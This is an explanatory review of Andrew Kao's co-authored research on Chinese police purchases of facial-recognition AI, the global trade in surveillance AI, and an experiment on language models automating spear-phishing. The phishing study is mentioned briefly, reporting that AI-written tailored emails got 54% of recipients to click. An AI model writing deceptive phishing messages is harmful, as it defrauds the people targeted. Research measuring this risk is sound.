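# Andrew Kao's Research on AI Surveillance States and Automated Spear-Phishing

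## Who Andrew Kao is and how the three studies were made

Andrew Kao is an economist completing a doctorate at Harvard University. He works on political economy, the study of how politics and the economy shape each other, and focuses on the role of new technology in both. Three studies he co-wrote are about artificial intelligence used to watch or deceive people. "AI-tocracy" is about China, where police bought more facial-recognition software after local unrest, and the firms that sold it went on to develop more products. In a companion paper, the same team tracked sales of surveillance AI across borders and found that China exports the most. The third study is an experiment on spear-phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to a particular recipient. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human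 experts.

### Career, co-authors and publications

According to his CV, Kao studied at the University of Chicago from 2016 to 2020, earning a BS in computational and applied mathematics and a BA in economics. There he worked as a research assistant to the economist Leonardo Bursztyn. From 2020 to 2022 he was a predoctoral fellow, a research job that many aspiring economists take before a doctorate, for David Yang, now a professor of economics at Harvard. The first working papers of "AI-tocracy" date from 2021, according to *Details about Andrew Kao*, the EconPapers index entry for his research, so the fellowship explains how he came to co-write a paper in a leading journal without a doctorate. Kao entered Harvard's doctoral programme in 2022 and has since taught in courses on the political economy of democracies and of non-democracies. In August 2026 Harvard still described him as a PhD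 candidate.

In 2025 Kao received a Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship. The payments company Stripe created the fellowship because it thought economists were studying AI too little. Fellows get at least $10,000, meet at conferences and may gain access to data from Stripe and its customers.

Both surveillance studies come from one team of four: Kao, Yang, Martin Beraja of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Noam Yuchtman of Oxford. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published "AI-tocracy" in August 2023. The team released the other study, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, through the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in January 2023 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) and revised it in April 2025 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 Kao listed it as invited for resubmission to the *American Economic Review*, which means the editors have asked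 for a new version but have not yet accepted the paper, so its numbers may still change.

Kao wrote the phishing study with a different group: Fredrik Heiding, Simon Lermen, Claudio Mayrink Verdun, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Arun Vishwanath. In a May 2025 curriculum vitae, Kao (2025) listed it as a 2024 working paper with a longer title and without Verdun as an author. The team presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and the journal *Expert Systems with Applications* published it in 2026 as "Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing".

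A reader cannot tell who contributed which idea to a joint paper, so the views in it belong to the whole team. The same goes for the surveillance team's columns for a wider public, of which Kao co-signed one for the policy site VoxEU in 2021 and two for its sister site VoxDev in 2023. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) wrote *China is exporting its AI surveillance state* without him. Project Syndicate, which ran the article in July 2024, summarized their conclusion as being that the exports "are eroding democratic institutions". That goes further than the abstract Kao co-signed, in which all four wrote that imports "coincide with" a broader decline in institutions and that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. The stronger claim belongs to the three professors, not to Kao. Nor did Kao choose the label "ugly", which Beraja gave to both papers when he sorted his research into the good,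 the bad and the ugly in a 2023 lecture, *AI and Governments*.

### Why AI might suit an autocrat

Economists have long expected autocracy to be bad for invention. Growth and new technology erode a ruler's wealth and power, which gives the ruler a reason to hold them back, and inventors have little reason to invent if the state can seize their firms. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) begin *AI-tocracy* with this view and some exceptions to it, including Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany. They argue that those regimes funded the technology because they drew political strength from it.

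AI could be another such case, for two reasons. First, it makes predictions, which are what a ruler worried about revolt would most like to have. Police can use it to identify and track people, predict who is likely to join the next protest, and target them with rewards and punishments beforehand. Second, AI depends on data, and states hold a great deal of it. Unlike most inputs, data can be reused, so a firm that trains its software on police footage can use what it has learned to make a product for shops.

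Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman had already shown, in an earlier paper without Kao, that access to government data through contracts helped Chinese AI firms develop commercial software. But nobody had good evidence that AI helps an autocrat keep control. It was also unclear whether contracts prompted by fear of unrest would do as much for innovation as ordinary ones. Firms that serve the police might be good only at police work, or might neglect their other customers to do it, and they might grow by taking staff and business from rivals, with no gain for the industry as a whole. "AI-tocracy" is the team's name for the cycle that would exist if AI strengthened the regime and the regime's spending advanced AI.

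In the trade paper, Beraja and colleagues asked whether trade could spread autocratic habits when the product is a surveillance system first developed for an autocracy. A common view since the 1990s has been that commerce spreads liberal institutions. Lawrence Summers, then US Treasury secretary, cited Korea, Taiwan and Argentina in a 1999 speech to show that development tends to bring democracy. The phishing study is about whether a language model can take over the research and writing that a tailored scam requires.

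### Counting unrest from the news

No government publishes a reliable count of protests against itself, so for both surveillance papers the team used GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone. GDELT's software extracts events from news reports worldwide, reducing a sentence to who did what to whom and assigning the action a standard code. If a newspaper reports that workers rallied outside a factory in Shenzhen on a Tuesday, GDELT should record one protest with that place and date.

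"AI-tocracy" uses 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020, drawn from three of GDELT's categories: protests, demands (such as for aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). Going by the averages in the paper, protests make up only about a quarter of the events and threats nearly half, so the word "unrest" can mislead by suggesting crowds.

Kao also used this database, GDELT, in *Protests* (Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, 2024), a survey article written with Yang, Yuchtman and Davide Cantoni of Munich. It describes 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. They compared nine public datasets and chose GDELT for its long time span and global coverage. Their main finding is that since around the Arab Spring of 2011, autocracies and weak democracies (countries below 7 on the Polity scale of political regimes) have had protests at a higher rate than mature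 democracies. They define a movement as protests that last more than ten days in a row or return on the same date each year, and protests in autocracies and weak democracies are 50% more likely to belong to one. A week after a movement's peak, the number of cities protesting has fallen by 40% on average, and by more in autocracies and weak democracies, which is consistent with crackdowns. A country's economic performance was a poor predictor of whether its people would protest in a given year.

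Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) tested GDELT's counts in *Science*, with poor results. They took 431,549 protest records up to July 2014, kept the 344,481 whose web links worked, and then removed duplicates, planned events and stories that were not about a protest. Only 21% of the working links pointed to a true protest. Against a hand-coded list of protests in Latin America, GDELT's series had an average correlation of 0.222, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GDELT had also kept adding news sources, so a spike in the data could reflect more unrest or just more sources. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) cites a later assessment that put accuracy at about 55% across key fields and redundancy at around 20%. Britain's Office for National Statistics warns users that GDELT will most likely not count as robust data.

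The 21% figure does not apply directly to "AI-tocracy", since nearly all of the Chinese data are later than the test and GDELT greatly expanded its sources and text analysis in 2014. The problem of duplicates may still apply. "AI-tocracy" and "Protests" both state that GDELT records a single event when several outlets cover the same one, but Wang and colleagues found heavy duplication and wrote that GDELT's makers never designed it to remove duplicates. If they are right, GDELT's event counts partly reflect how much attention each event got.

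Censorship is a further problem in China. An event that no outlet reports never enters any such database, as David Lazer, one of Wang's co-authors, told Northeastern University. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and cite an argument that the central government finds these reports useful for learning what local officials would rather hide. They also compared their counts with those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and found very similar levels. If censorship drove the results, one would expect protests to show a different pattern from the less sensitive threats, but they do not.

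Random errors in the measure of unrest are less harmful than they sound, because they usually make its effect look smaller than it is. The team also added up events by quarter, and Wang and colleagues found that rival databases agree better over longer periods than day by day. Errors correlated with police spending would seriously bias the results, for instance if reporters arrived in a city in the same months that its police were expanding anyway. "Protests" acknowledges that the machine coding is "inherently subject to measurement error" and calls for better data.

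### From correlation to cause

Suppose the counts are good enough. Cities with more unrest might still buy more surveillance software for reasons that have nothing to do with the unrest, such as being large and rich. The usual first remedy is fixed effects, controls that remove constant differences between places and shocks common to all places in a period. The basic equation in "AI-tocracy" is:

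AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β Unrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

The left side of the equation measures the facial-recognition contracts that police and other security agencies in prefecture *i* (a unit of local government below the province) signed in the quarter after *t*. The number of interest, β, measures how much those purchases rise with unrest. The term γ gives each prefecture its own constant. This accounts for lasting differences between places, since a big city may always have more protests and more software than a small one. The estimate therefore depends on how each prefecture departs from its own normal level. The term α does the same for each quarter, which accounts for nationwide changes such as a fall in camera prices. X stands for local traits, such as population or income, whose influence may change over time, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain.

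Fixed effects cannot account for something that changes in one place at one time. For example, a new police chief who favors crackdowns might provoke protests and order software in the same spring. To address this, the team used weather as an instrumental variable, an outside factor that shifts the supposed cause but should affect the outcome only through that cause. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets, but it doesn't give police departments a reason to buy facial recognition.

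Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly in China, so the team combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in the country that day. The harder condition to meet is that weather must affect police purchases only through unrest, and no test can fully confirm this. Storms can hurt a local economy and reduce the tax revenue that pays for software, so Beraja and colleagues also control for local income and government revenue.

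In the trade paper, the team compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots, because some pairs of countries trade more technology in general. Kao also used a comparison group in a 2025 working paper with Karthik Tadepalli on economic espionage against US firms. They gathered publicly disclosed cases from 1995 to 2024 and found that revenue and research spending at targeted firms fall by roughly 40% within five years. Because spies do not pick firms at random, Kao and Tadepalli also looked at firms that spies targeted without success. Those firms show no such fall, which suggests that the theft did the harm and that the victims were not already heading for trouble. Cases that never became public may look different. Kao and Tadepalli also expected firms to become more guarded afterwards but found little sign of it, as the victims kept patenting with foreign inventors much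 as before.

All of these are observational studies, in which researchers analyse what happened without controlling who received which treatment. In a randomised experiment, chance decides this, and with enough people the groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. Researchers can't randomly assign riots to Chinese prefectures, but they can easily randomise which emails people receive, so the phishing study did not need weather or fixed effects. Its weakness was its small sample. It split 101 participants into four groups of about 25, so a single extra click moves a group's result by about four percentage points.

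## Unrest, police purchases and AI firms in China

"AI-tocracy" provides good evidence that unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition software, and fairly good evidence that the firms they buy from then develop more products. Its evidence is weakest for the claim that the software reduces later unrest.

### The contracts and the firms

The unrest counts come from GDELT, and the purchases come from a database that China's Ministry of Finance maintains. Beraja and colleagues took 2,997,105 contracts from the database that all levels of government signed between 2013 and 2019. They searched these for 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, from specialists such as Yitu to a unit of the conglomerate Baidu, and found 28,023 contracts between those firms and public security agencies. Only 14% of the firms won such a contract, but those that did won an average of about 26.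 In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

"Public security" here covers the police, border control, the Communist Party's political and legal committees, and "smart city" offices, some of which may only have wanted to guard their own buildings. The results hold when the team leaves out the doubtful cases.

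Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the team used these registrations to measure innovation. As a check, they looked for the 103 software releases listed in the share prospectus of MegVii, a large facial-recognition company, and found all of them in the data. The team then labeled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. The network's median accuracy was 72%, so the split between government and commercial software is much rougher than the total count. The team put products with no clear customer in a third, general category to avoid overstating the commercial count.

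### Unrest and police purchases

In the main estimate, when a prefecture's unrest rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), its police AI contracts in the next quarter rise by 0.20 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.043, so the likely range is about 0.12 to 0.28. Controlling for local output, population, government revenue or earlier AI purchases barely changes the result.

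One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events in a prefecture in a quarter, and one standard deviation of police AI contracts is 3.5. An increase of 18.5 events is associated with about 0.7 more contracts, or one extra contract for every 27 events. Most prefectures never see such a jump, since the average is only 2.4 events a quarter. If an average prefecture's unrest doubled, the estimate implies 0.09 more contracts on top of the usual 1.7, a rise of about 5%. The effect is large only in the few prefectures with dozens of events. This conversion is approximate because the published averages do not match the published totals. An average of 2.4 events across 8,167 prefecture-quarters would make nearly 20,000 events, but the published total is 9,267.

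The timing suggests that police were reacting to unrest. Their purchases were only slightly higher just before it, jumped in the following quarter and then faded.

To build the weather instrument, the team combined 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, from 260 stations with each other and with unrest elsewhere. Because there were too many combinations to choose from by hand, they used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the useful predictors. The top predictor was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. When they used only the unrest that weather predicts, the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.38, with a standard error of 0.084. But the method splits the data at random, and the estimate depends on the split. The median estimate over 100 different splits was 0.24, so 0.38 is probably too high.

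Beraja and colleagues partly tested whether weather affects purchases other than through unrest. If storms hit police budgets directly, for example, weather alone should predict purchases even without unrest elsewhere, but they found that it does not. The instrument also depends on unrest in other places, and the quarterly controls remove only the reactions that all prefectures share. If police in stormy regions respond more to distant unrest than police in dry ones, and buy software before anything happens locally, the method would wrongly attribute those purchases to local events.

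After a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, police purchases of high-resolution cameras also rose, by 0.44 standard deviations. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new hires went to desk jobs. The team takes this as a sign that police were changing how they worked rather than buying software for show. The next step is harder because several things changed at once.

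### Does the software reduce unrest?

One cannot simply compare places that have a lot of police AI with places that have little, because unrest is one of the reasons they bought it. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favors unrest has less effect where police already own more AI:

Unrestᵢₜ = β₁AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Weatherᵢₜ + β₃(Weatherᵢₜ × AIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

AI now stands for all the AI the local police had bought up to the previous quarter, and Weather is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. If the software works, β₃ should be negative. The team estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23, so in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the effect of the weather falls by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The standard error of β₃ is 0.115, so the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. With all the controls, the estimate is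 slightly larger, at −0.27, and a little easier to distinguish from zero. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect.

The team found that unrest rose less in prefectures with more police AI under conditions that usually bring it. This falls well short of showing that AI made China's cities calmer overall. When the weather is average, β₁ gives the whole effect of police AI, and it is tiny. One standard deviation more AI is associated with about one fewer event every seven quarters.

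The weather may be close to random, but the authors acknowledge that the stock of AI is not. Better local government could explain why weather has less effect on protests in places that buy more AI, but then AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks should show the same pattern. Its estimated effect is small and statistically unclear. A history of unrest does not explain the pattern either, nor do the promotion prospects of local leaders, who might have suppressed protests by other means to advance their careers. Controlling for police hiring leaves the estimate at −0.27. These checks are sensible, but they don't account for civilians who watch their neighbors for the state.

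### What the winning firms did next

The team then followed firms before and after their first police contract. They classed a contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter, a proxy for the motive, which they did not observe. Two years after such a contract, firms had released 10.7 more products than otherwise expected (standard error 3.7), an increase of about 49%. About 3.5 of the extra products were for government (standard error 1.5) and 5.1 were for commercial customers (standard error 2.4), with the rest in the general category. Before the contract, the winning firms had not been releasing more software or growing faster than other firms.

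A firm that wins a police contract during unrest may have good connections, which could help it in other ways. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared these firms with others whose first contract came from a non-police agency in an equally restless place. The police contractors still gained 9.8 more products (standard error 3.4). Controlling for the size of the firm and the contract shrinks the gap to 4.0 (3.8), which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The team considers these controls too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the growth came from police data and how much from police money. When unrest is predicted from the weather, the gap is 4.1 (1.7) even with these controls, which is better evidence. The police contractors also produced more software for storing and managing data, as one would expect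 if the police had given them a lot of it.

Police contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with non-police contracts. This result has the least evidence behind it, because only 1% of firms with a politically motivated contract, perhaps a dozen, exported at all between 2014 and 2021.

The team found no sign that the winners had grown at the expense of firms that never won a contract. In places with unrest, those firms released 24 more products over two years, which the team sees as a possible benefit spreading from the winners. But 24 is more than twice the winners' own gain, so I suspect something else was happening in those places, such as a local technology boom.

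It is unknown whether the gains carry over to other kinds of AI. The data cover only facial-recognition firms, so they cannot show whether police demand drew engineers and money away from, say, translation or medical AI. Most of the new products are also small advances, or "micro-inventions" in the paper's terms.

### What the authors conclude

Yuchtman, Kao and colleagues (2021) subtitled their VoxEU column, *Autocratic AI dystopias*, "From science fiction to social science fact". In the VoxEU podcast episode *AI*, Yuchtman discussed how government orders that help entrepreneurs may hurt protest.

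The journal article's conclusions are more cautious than that subtitle. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, so innovation in China may entrench the regime instead of loosening it. But they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI "(yet)", or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They also accept that the cycle can fail if autocracy discourages innovation in other ways.

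### Fewer protests or less dissent?

MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* states that the technology "quells dissent", but the study counted only reported events. Police with better software might also be better at keeping protests out of the news, in which case the data would show a fall that never happened. AI weakens the effect of weather on protests and on the less sensitive threats in much the same way, which makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

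Even if protest really falls, people's opinions may not have changed. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance deterred people from civic activity because they feared punishment. Digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy, apparently because no person intrudes on anyone's private life.

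Some people may like the cameras. Feng, Ma and colleagues, in *Keeping an Eye on the Villain*, studied Chinese cities from 2014 to 2019 and found that crime fell faster where cameras were denser, and that people there were more satisfied with the government. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, used two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. They argue that surveillance makes people more compliant in daily life, but that the effect fades as people get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. "AI-tocracy" measures the stock of AI but not how long people have lived with it, so it could miss such a decline.

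Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent as digital control has deepened. This suggests that facial recognition has not solved the regime's problem with protest, but it does not contradict "AI-tocracy", since unrest might have risen even more without the software.

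### Cameras or informants?

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders give the technology too much credit. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he called labor and organization the backbone of Chinese surveillance and estimated that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million ordinary informants, most of them unpaid. He also warned that procurement records show what hardware the state has bought, but not how the system works. This warning applies to "AI-tocracy", which counts contracts and so cannot show whether police used the software well, or at all.

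Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that a mask or a hat easily defeats cameras, whereas nobody knows which colleague is an informant. The system watches known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. Another reason Pei gave for the state's slow response to the protests against COVID lockdowns in late 2022 was that they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty.

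Pei's account suggests a problem for "AI-tocracy". About a decade before the 2024 interview, China began a nationwide rollout of grid management, which divides cities into units of roughly 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols and reports trouble. Police were buying facial recognition at the same time. If the cities that bought the most AI also had the most active attendants, "AI-tocracy" would attribute the effect of the attendants' work to AI. Controlling for police hiring would not fix this, because attendants aren't police.

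SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* found that human and digital surveillance both reduce protests, but that only adding human agents, not cameras, makes a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. Agents lose one point in their evaluations for failing to keep patrol records, and two to five for failing to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

The finding on cameras is similar to one in "AI-tocracy", where Beraja and colleagues found that cameras alone did not weaken the effect of weather. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, attributes the inconsistent findings in this field partly to researchers treating all digital surveillance as one thing. It distinguishes visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves, from algorithms that identify people so that the state can intervene.

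In a separate article on Chinese counties, Xu (2020) starts from the idea that dictators do not know which citizens oppose them. PoliSciData's *Digital Surveillance Shifts Authoritarian Tactics* summarizes Xu's finding that targeted arrests increased as counties adopted digital surveillance, which supports the view that the technology helps police find particular people. None of this work repeats the "AI-tocracy" analysis, although that paper's team has posted its data in a public archive at Harvard.

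### Newer AI

The contract records end in 2019 and the unrest records in 2020, before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Police probably still want facial recognition. China has since written rules on the technology, but Laursen writes in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that security forces will not need permission to identify people with it. A lack of money may limit police purchases more than these rules do. Local governments pay about 85% of the domestic security budget, Pei told Cheung, and many are short of funds. High-tech surveillance is expensive to maintain, partly because China's dust means cameras need constant cleaning. If local governments cut back, firms lose the orders that "AI-tocracy" credits with driving innovation.

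Some newer systems monitor the surveillance workers themselves. In January 2026 the Population Studies and Training Center (2026) at Brown University described research on Chinese cities that track grid workers with GPS, body cameras and AI-powered "smart platforms". Workers must upload live photos to prove they are on patrol. Cities that did this had significantly fewer protests. Here AI makes human surveillance more reliable, so Pei's informants and the economists' software may be more complementary than they first appear.

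Language models fit the "AI-tocracy" mechanism less well because the state influences them partly through regulation. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes rules that require generative AI services to verify users' identities, govern content and have humans review politically sensitive functions. Having to screen content mostly adds to a firm's costs, whereas a police contract brings revenue and perhaps data, so there is no reason to expect the same boost to innovation from these rules.

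The data also differ, because fear may change what people post but not their faces. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper by Eddie Yang, who found that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression, because people hide what they think and the AI has less to learn from. Accuracy falls most in a crisis, when people reveal their real views. More data did not easily fix this, but Yang found that material from the free world can help, so a model trained on foreign text might partly avoid the problem.

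Anastasopoulos and Lian add that prediction is much harder than recognition. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police must then either investigate everyone flagged or ignore the alarms. Better models would make fewer errors, but as long as real threats are this rare, even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than true ones. AI is more dependable when police already have a suspect and want to confirm who someone is, which is what facial recognition does best.

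## The world trade in surveillance AI

Some of the firms that grew through Chinese police contracts also sell abroad. In the trade paper, Beraja and colleagues found that China exports surveillance AI to more countries than any other country does. Its sales are skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies, which buy more in years of unrest. The evidence on what the systems did in the importing countries is much weaker than the evidence on where they were sold.

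### Collecting the deals

The team couldn't answer these questions with customs records, because the standard trade categories have no code for AI, so they built a list of deals from public announcements. They started with the bibliography of *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They used software to download the 1,300 sources listed there and extract the buying country, selling country, firm and year, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described a deal.

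The team then searched the websites and news coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report, 15,351 sources in all, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. Carnegie wanted to raise awareness of surveillance states, so its choice of firms might have been skewed. To correct for that, the team also went through 2,878 facial-recognition companies in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final dataset contains 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

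The deals vary a lot. In 2015 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sold Laos a "safe city" system, a package that typically connects street cameras to police command centres. In 2018 the German firm Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The database counts each of these as one deal. It also includes sales to private companies, since many are government subcontractors. Contract values are available for only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest.

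The data leave out deals that nobody announced. To test their search, the team reread 206 sources about Google that the software had rejected and found only two deals among them. The software evidently rejects few sources that report deals, but this test doesn't measure how many deals firms kept quiet.

The list of deals did not grow between the first full version of the paper and the latest. In January 2023 Beraja and colleagues already had all 1,636, with 250 for China and 215 for the United States. Their introduction gave lower figures for the two countries, 201 and 128, which look like leftovers from an earlier count. Wired's article *China Is the World's Biggest Face Recognition Dealer* treated the lower figures as counts of face recognition deals and the higher ones as counts of AI deals in general, but the paper describes all 1,636 as trade in facial recognition. By 2025 the team was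 calling the same deals "surveillance AI". The team also expanded its information about buyers, adding data on elections and foreign aid in a July 2023 draft and on arms imports, Chinese investment and changes of regime in the 2025 version.

### China's lead

The main analysis is limited to the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals. In this sample, China has 238 deals with 83 countries, and the United States has 211 deals with 57. The paper describes this as "roughly twice as many countries", but the ratio is about one and a half. The description was more accurate in January 2023, when the US count was 48 countries.

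China exports a great deal of everything, so the team tested for comparative advantage, which means exporting relatively more of one product than of others, compared with other countries. They took 16 customs categories of advanced goods and asked, for every pair of countries and every technology, whether one country sold any to the other:

Tradeᵢⱼₛ = β₀ + β₁Chinaᵢ + β₂AIₛ + β₃(Chinaᵢ × AIₛ) + δXᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₛ

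Here *i* is the exporter, *j* the importer and *s* the technology. X stands for traits such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. The estimate of β₂ is −0.356, so exporters other than China are 35.6 percentage points less likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country than to sell it another advanced good.

The estimate of β₃ is 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. It measures the difference between two gaps. China is 11.8 points (−0.356 + 0.474) more likely to sell AI than other advanced goods, while other countries are 35.6 points less likely to do so. The paper incorrectly reports 47.4 points as the gap between China's AI exports and its other advanced exports, which is only 11.8 points.

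Only 33 of the 100 countries export any surveillance AI, so "everyone else" is weak competition. The same calculation against the United States alone gives China a smaller but still clear advantage of 17 points (standard error 4).

The customs categories are an odd comparison for software, since they include steam turbines and radioactive materials. They also come from official trade statistics, whereas an AI deal enters the data only if someone publicised it. The authors respond that they look only at whether two countries traded at all, which is easier to compare than amounts, and that counting deals instead gives similar results. The comparison works as long as Chinese firms are about as willing to announce a sale as firms elsewhere.

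US firms might be less willing to announce sales to dictators, but Beraja and colleagues cite a US company's press release about a deal with Kuwait as evidence that firms announce them anyway. When the researchers drop the United States from the data, China's advantage over the remaining countries is 49 points instead of 47. Secrecy affects Chinese deals too, since many Huawei contracts forbid the buyer to disclose their contents, according to CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a research summary from a Stanford centre that studies democracy.

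The authors suggest that China's lead comes from a home-market effect, in which heavy demand at home makes an industry strong enough to export. That demand came from Chinese police, who also supplied data. The government also subsidised AI firms and helped them recruit, and the trade data can't separate these influences.

### Who buys from China

The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample made 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States. The average mature democracy made 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States. These averages imply that about 60% of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies. However, the July 2023 draft, which has the same averages, gives the share as 44%.

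The formal test compares China's AI exports with its other advanced exports. Surveillance AI leans towards autocracies and weak democracies by 22 percentage points, with a standard error of 10 and a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42. China's other advanced exports go about equally to these countries and to stronger democracies, and none of them has a similar lean. The equivalent US estimate is −1.5 points, with a standard error of 8.

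Unannounced US deals could affect the American estimate but not the Chinese one, which uses only Chinese exports. If US firms hide their sales to autocrats, the true US figure is higher than estimated, and the contrast with China is smaller.

US firms' own export limits don't seem to explain the contrast, since it was already there before them. Three of the 23 US firms in the data had publicly ruled out certain sales. IBM's limits depended on the type of regime, Microsoft refused to sell to police departments, and Google refused to sell to governments at all. The first of these policies dates from 2018, so the team repeated the analysis with earlier deals only. In those deals, US exports leaned away from autocracies and weak democracies by 23 points (standard error 10), and China's leaned towards them by 17 (10). However, the Chinese estimates in this check are identical, in every column,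 to those in a separate check that uses only the Carnegie sources, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

Chinese aid could also explain the lean, because a country with Chinese-built infrastructure might buy Chinese cameras to match. But the lean was still 22 points after the team controlled for aid, and countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

### Buying in years of unrest

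The third finding comes from following countries over time. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rises by one standard deviation, the chance of a surveillance AI deal with China that year rises by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. That would be a large change, because these countries made about 110 deals with China in 14 years, so a country's chance of making one in a typical year was at most about 15%. But the standard errors are 4 to 5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The team found no such rise in the years before or after the unrest, and none in mature democracies.

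*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by the political scientists Carter and Carter, describes one such case in Cameroon, where the government advertised a contract with Huawei in February 2017, during a crisis in the country's English-speaking regions. On the front page of the main state newspaper, the government promised 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices and nine command centres.

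According to the paper's abstract, the imports come "following domestic unrest", but annual data can't show which came first. A deal in March and a riot in October would be counted the same way as a riot followed by a deal. The measure of unrest, which uses GDELT's news-based event data, is also much broader than the one in "AI-tocracy". It covers 12 of GDELT's 20 types of event, including coercion, investigations and assaults, and one of the paper's sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting activists. Some of this "unrest" is therefore government repression, and part of the finding may be that governments buy surveillance systems when they are already cracking down.

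Beraja and colleagues also report that unrest does not raise imports from the United States. The US estimates are larger than the Chinese ones, at 0.11 to 0.24 against 0.07 to 0.10, but the US standard errors are about 0.14 or 0.15. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show whether unrest affects imports from the two countries differently.

Countries import more Chinese arms in years of unrest, as they do surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction does not rise in those years. This fits the idea that governments under pressure were looking for means of control, and not just doing more business with China.

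### Elections and later democratisation

The team used NELDA, a dataset on national elections, to test whether institutions declined in countries that bought Chinese AI. They built an index of whether elections were fair and peaceful, whether the media were biased and whether monitors were present, and compared its values for 2005–2007 with those for the last years available, around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, importing one standard deviation more Chinese AI in years of high unrest is associated with a fall of 0.53 to 0.70 in the index (standard error about 0.21). That is large relative to the average gap between mature democracies and the other countries, which is about 0.7. Mature democracies that imported Chinese AI had no clear decline.

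The authors call the imports and the decline possible "joint outcomes" of a government's pursuit of more control, and do not present the decline as an effect of the technology. If the decline is similar whichever country sells the technology, the explanation probably lies with the buyer. The US results support this reading. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States during unrest had a similar decline, of 0.54 to 0.68, although standard errors of 0.34 to 0.58 make these estimates much less certain.

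Even the association is less certain than the main estimate suggests. The fall is only about 0.2, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, for smart-city deals, where the link might be clearest because the customer is explicitly a government. Riots and protests after an election also lower a country's score on the index. A country prone to unrest will therefore tend to score worse whatever it buys, and controlling for total unrest may not fully remove this effect.

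The results also differ across the parts of the index. In the main comparison, elections became less peaceful and monitoring got worse, but there was no clear change in fairness. A second method, which follows countries year by year, also shows a decline in peacefulness, but it shows a drop in fairness and none in monitoring.

The team also looked at which countries later became consolidated democracies. Only 1 of the 21 countries that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest became one, compared with 5 of the other 23. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. The team acknowledges that the sample is small.

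### Chinese supply or buyers' demand?

Beraja told Wired that Chinese exports could push the buying countries towards autocracy when they might otherwise have grown more democratic. The main alternative explanation is that governments which already want more control buy from China because it sells what they want at a good price.

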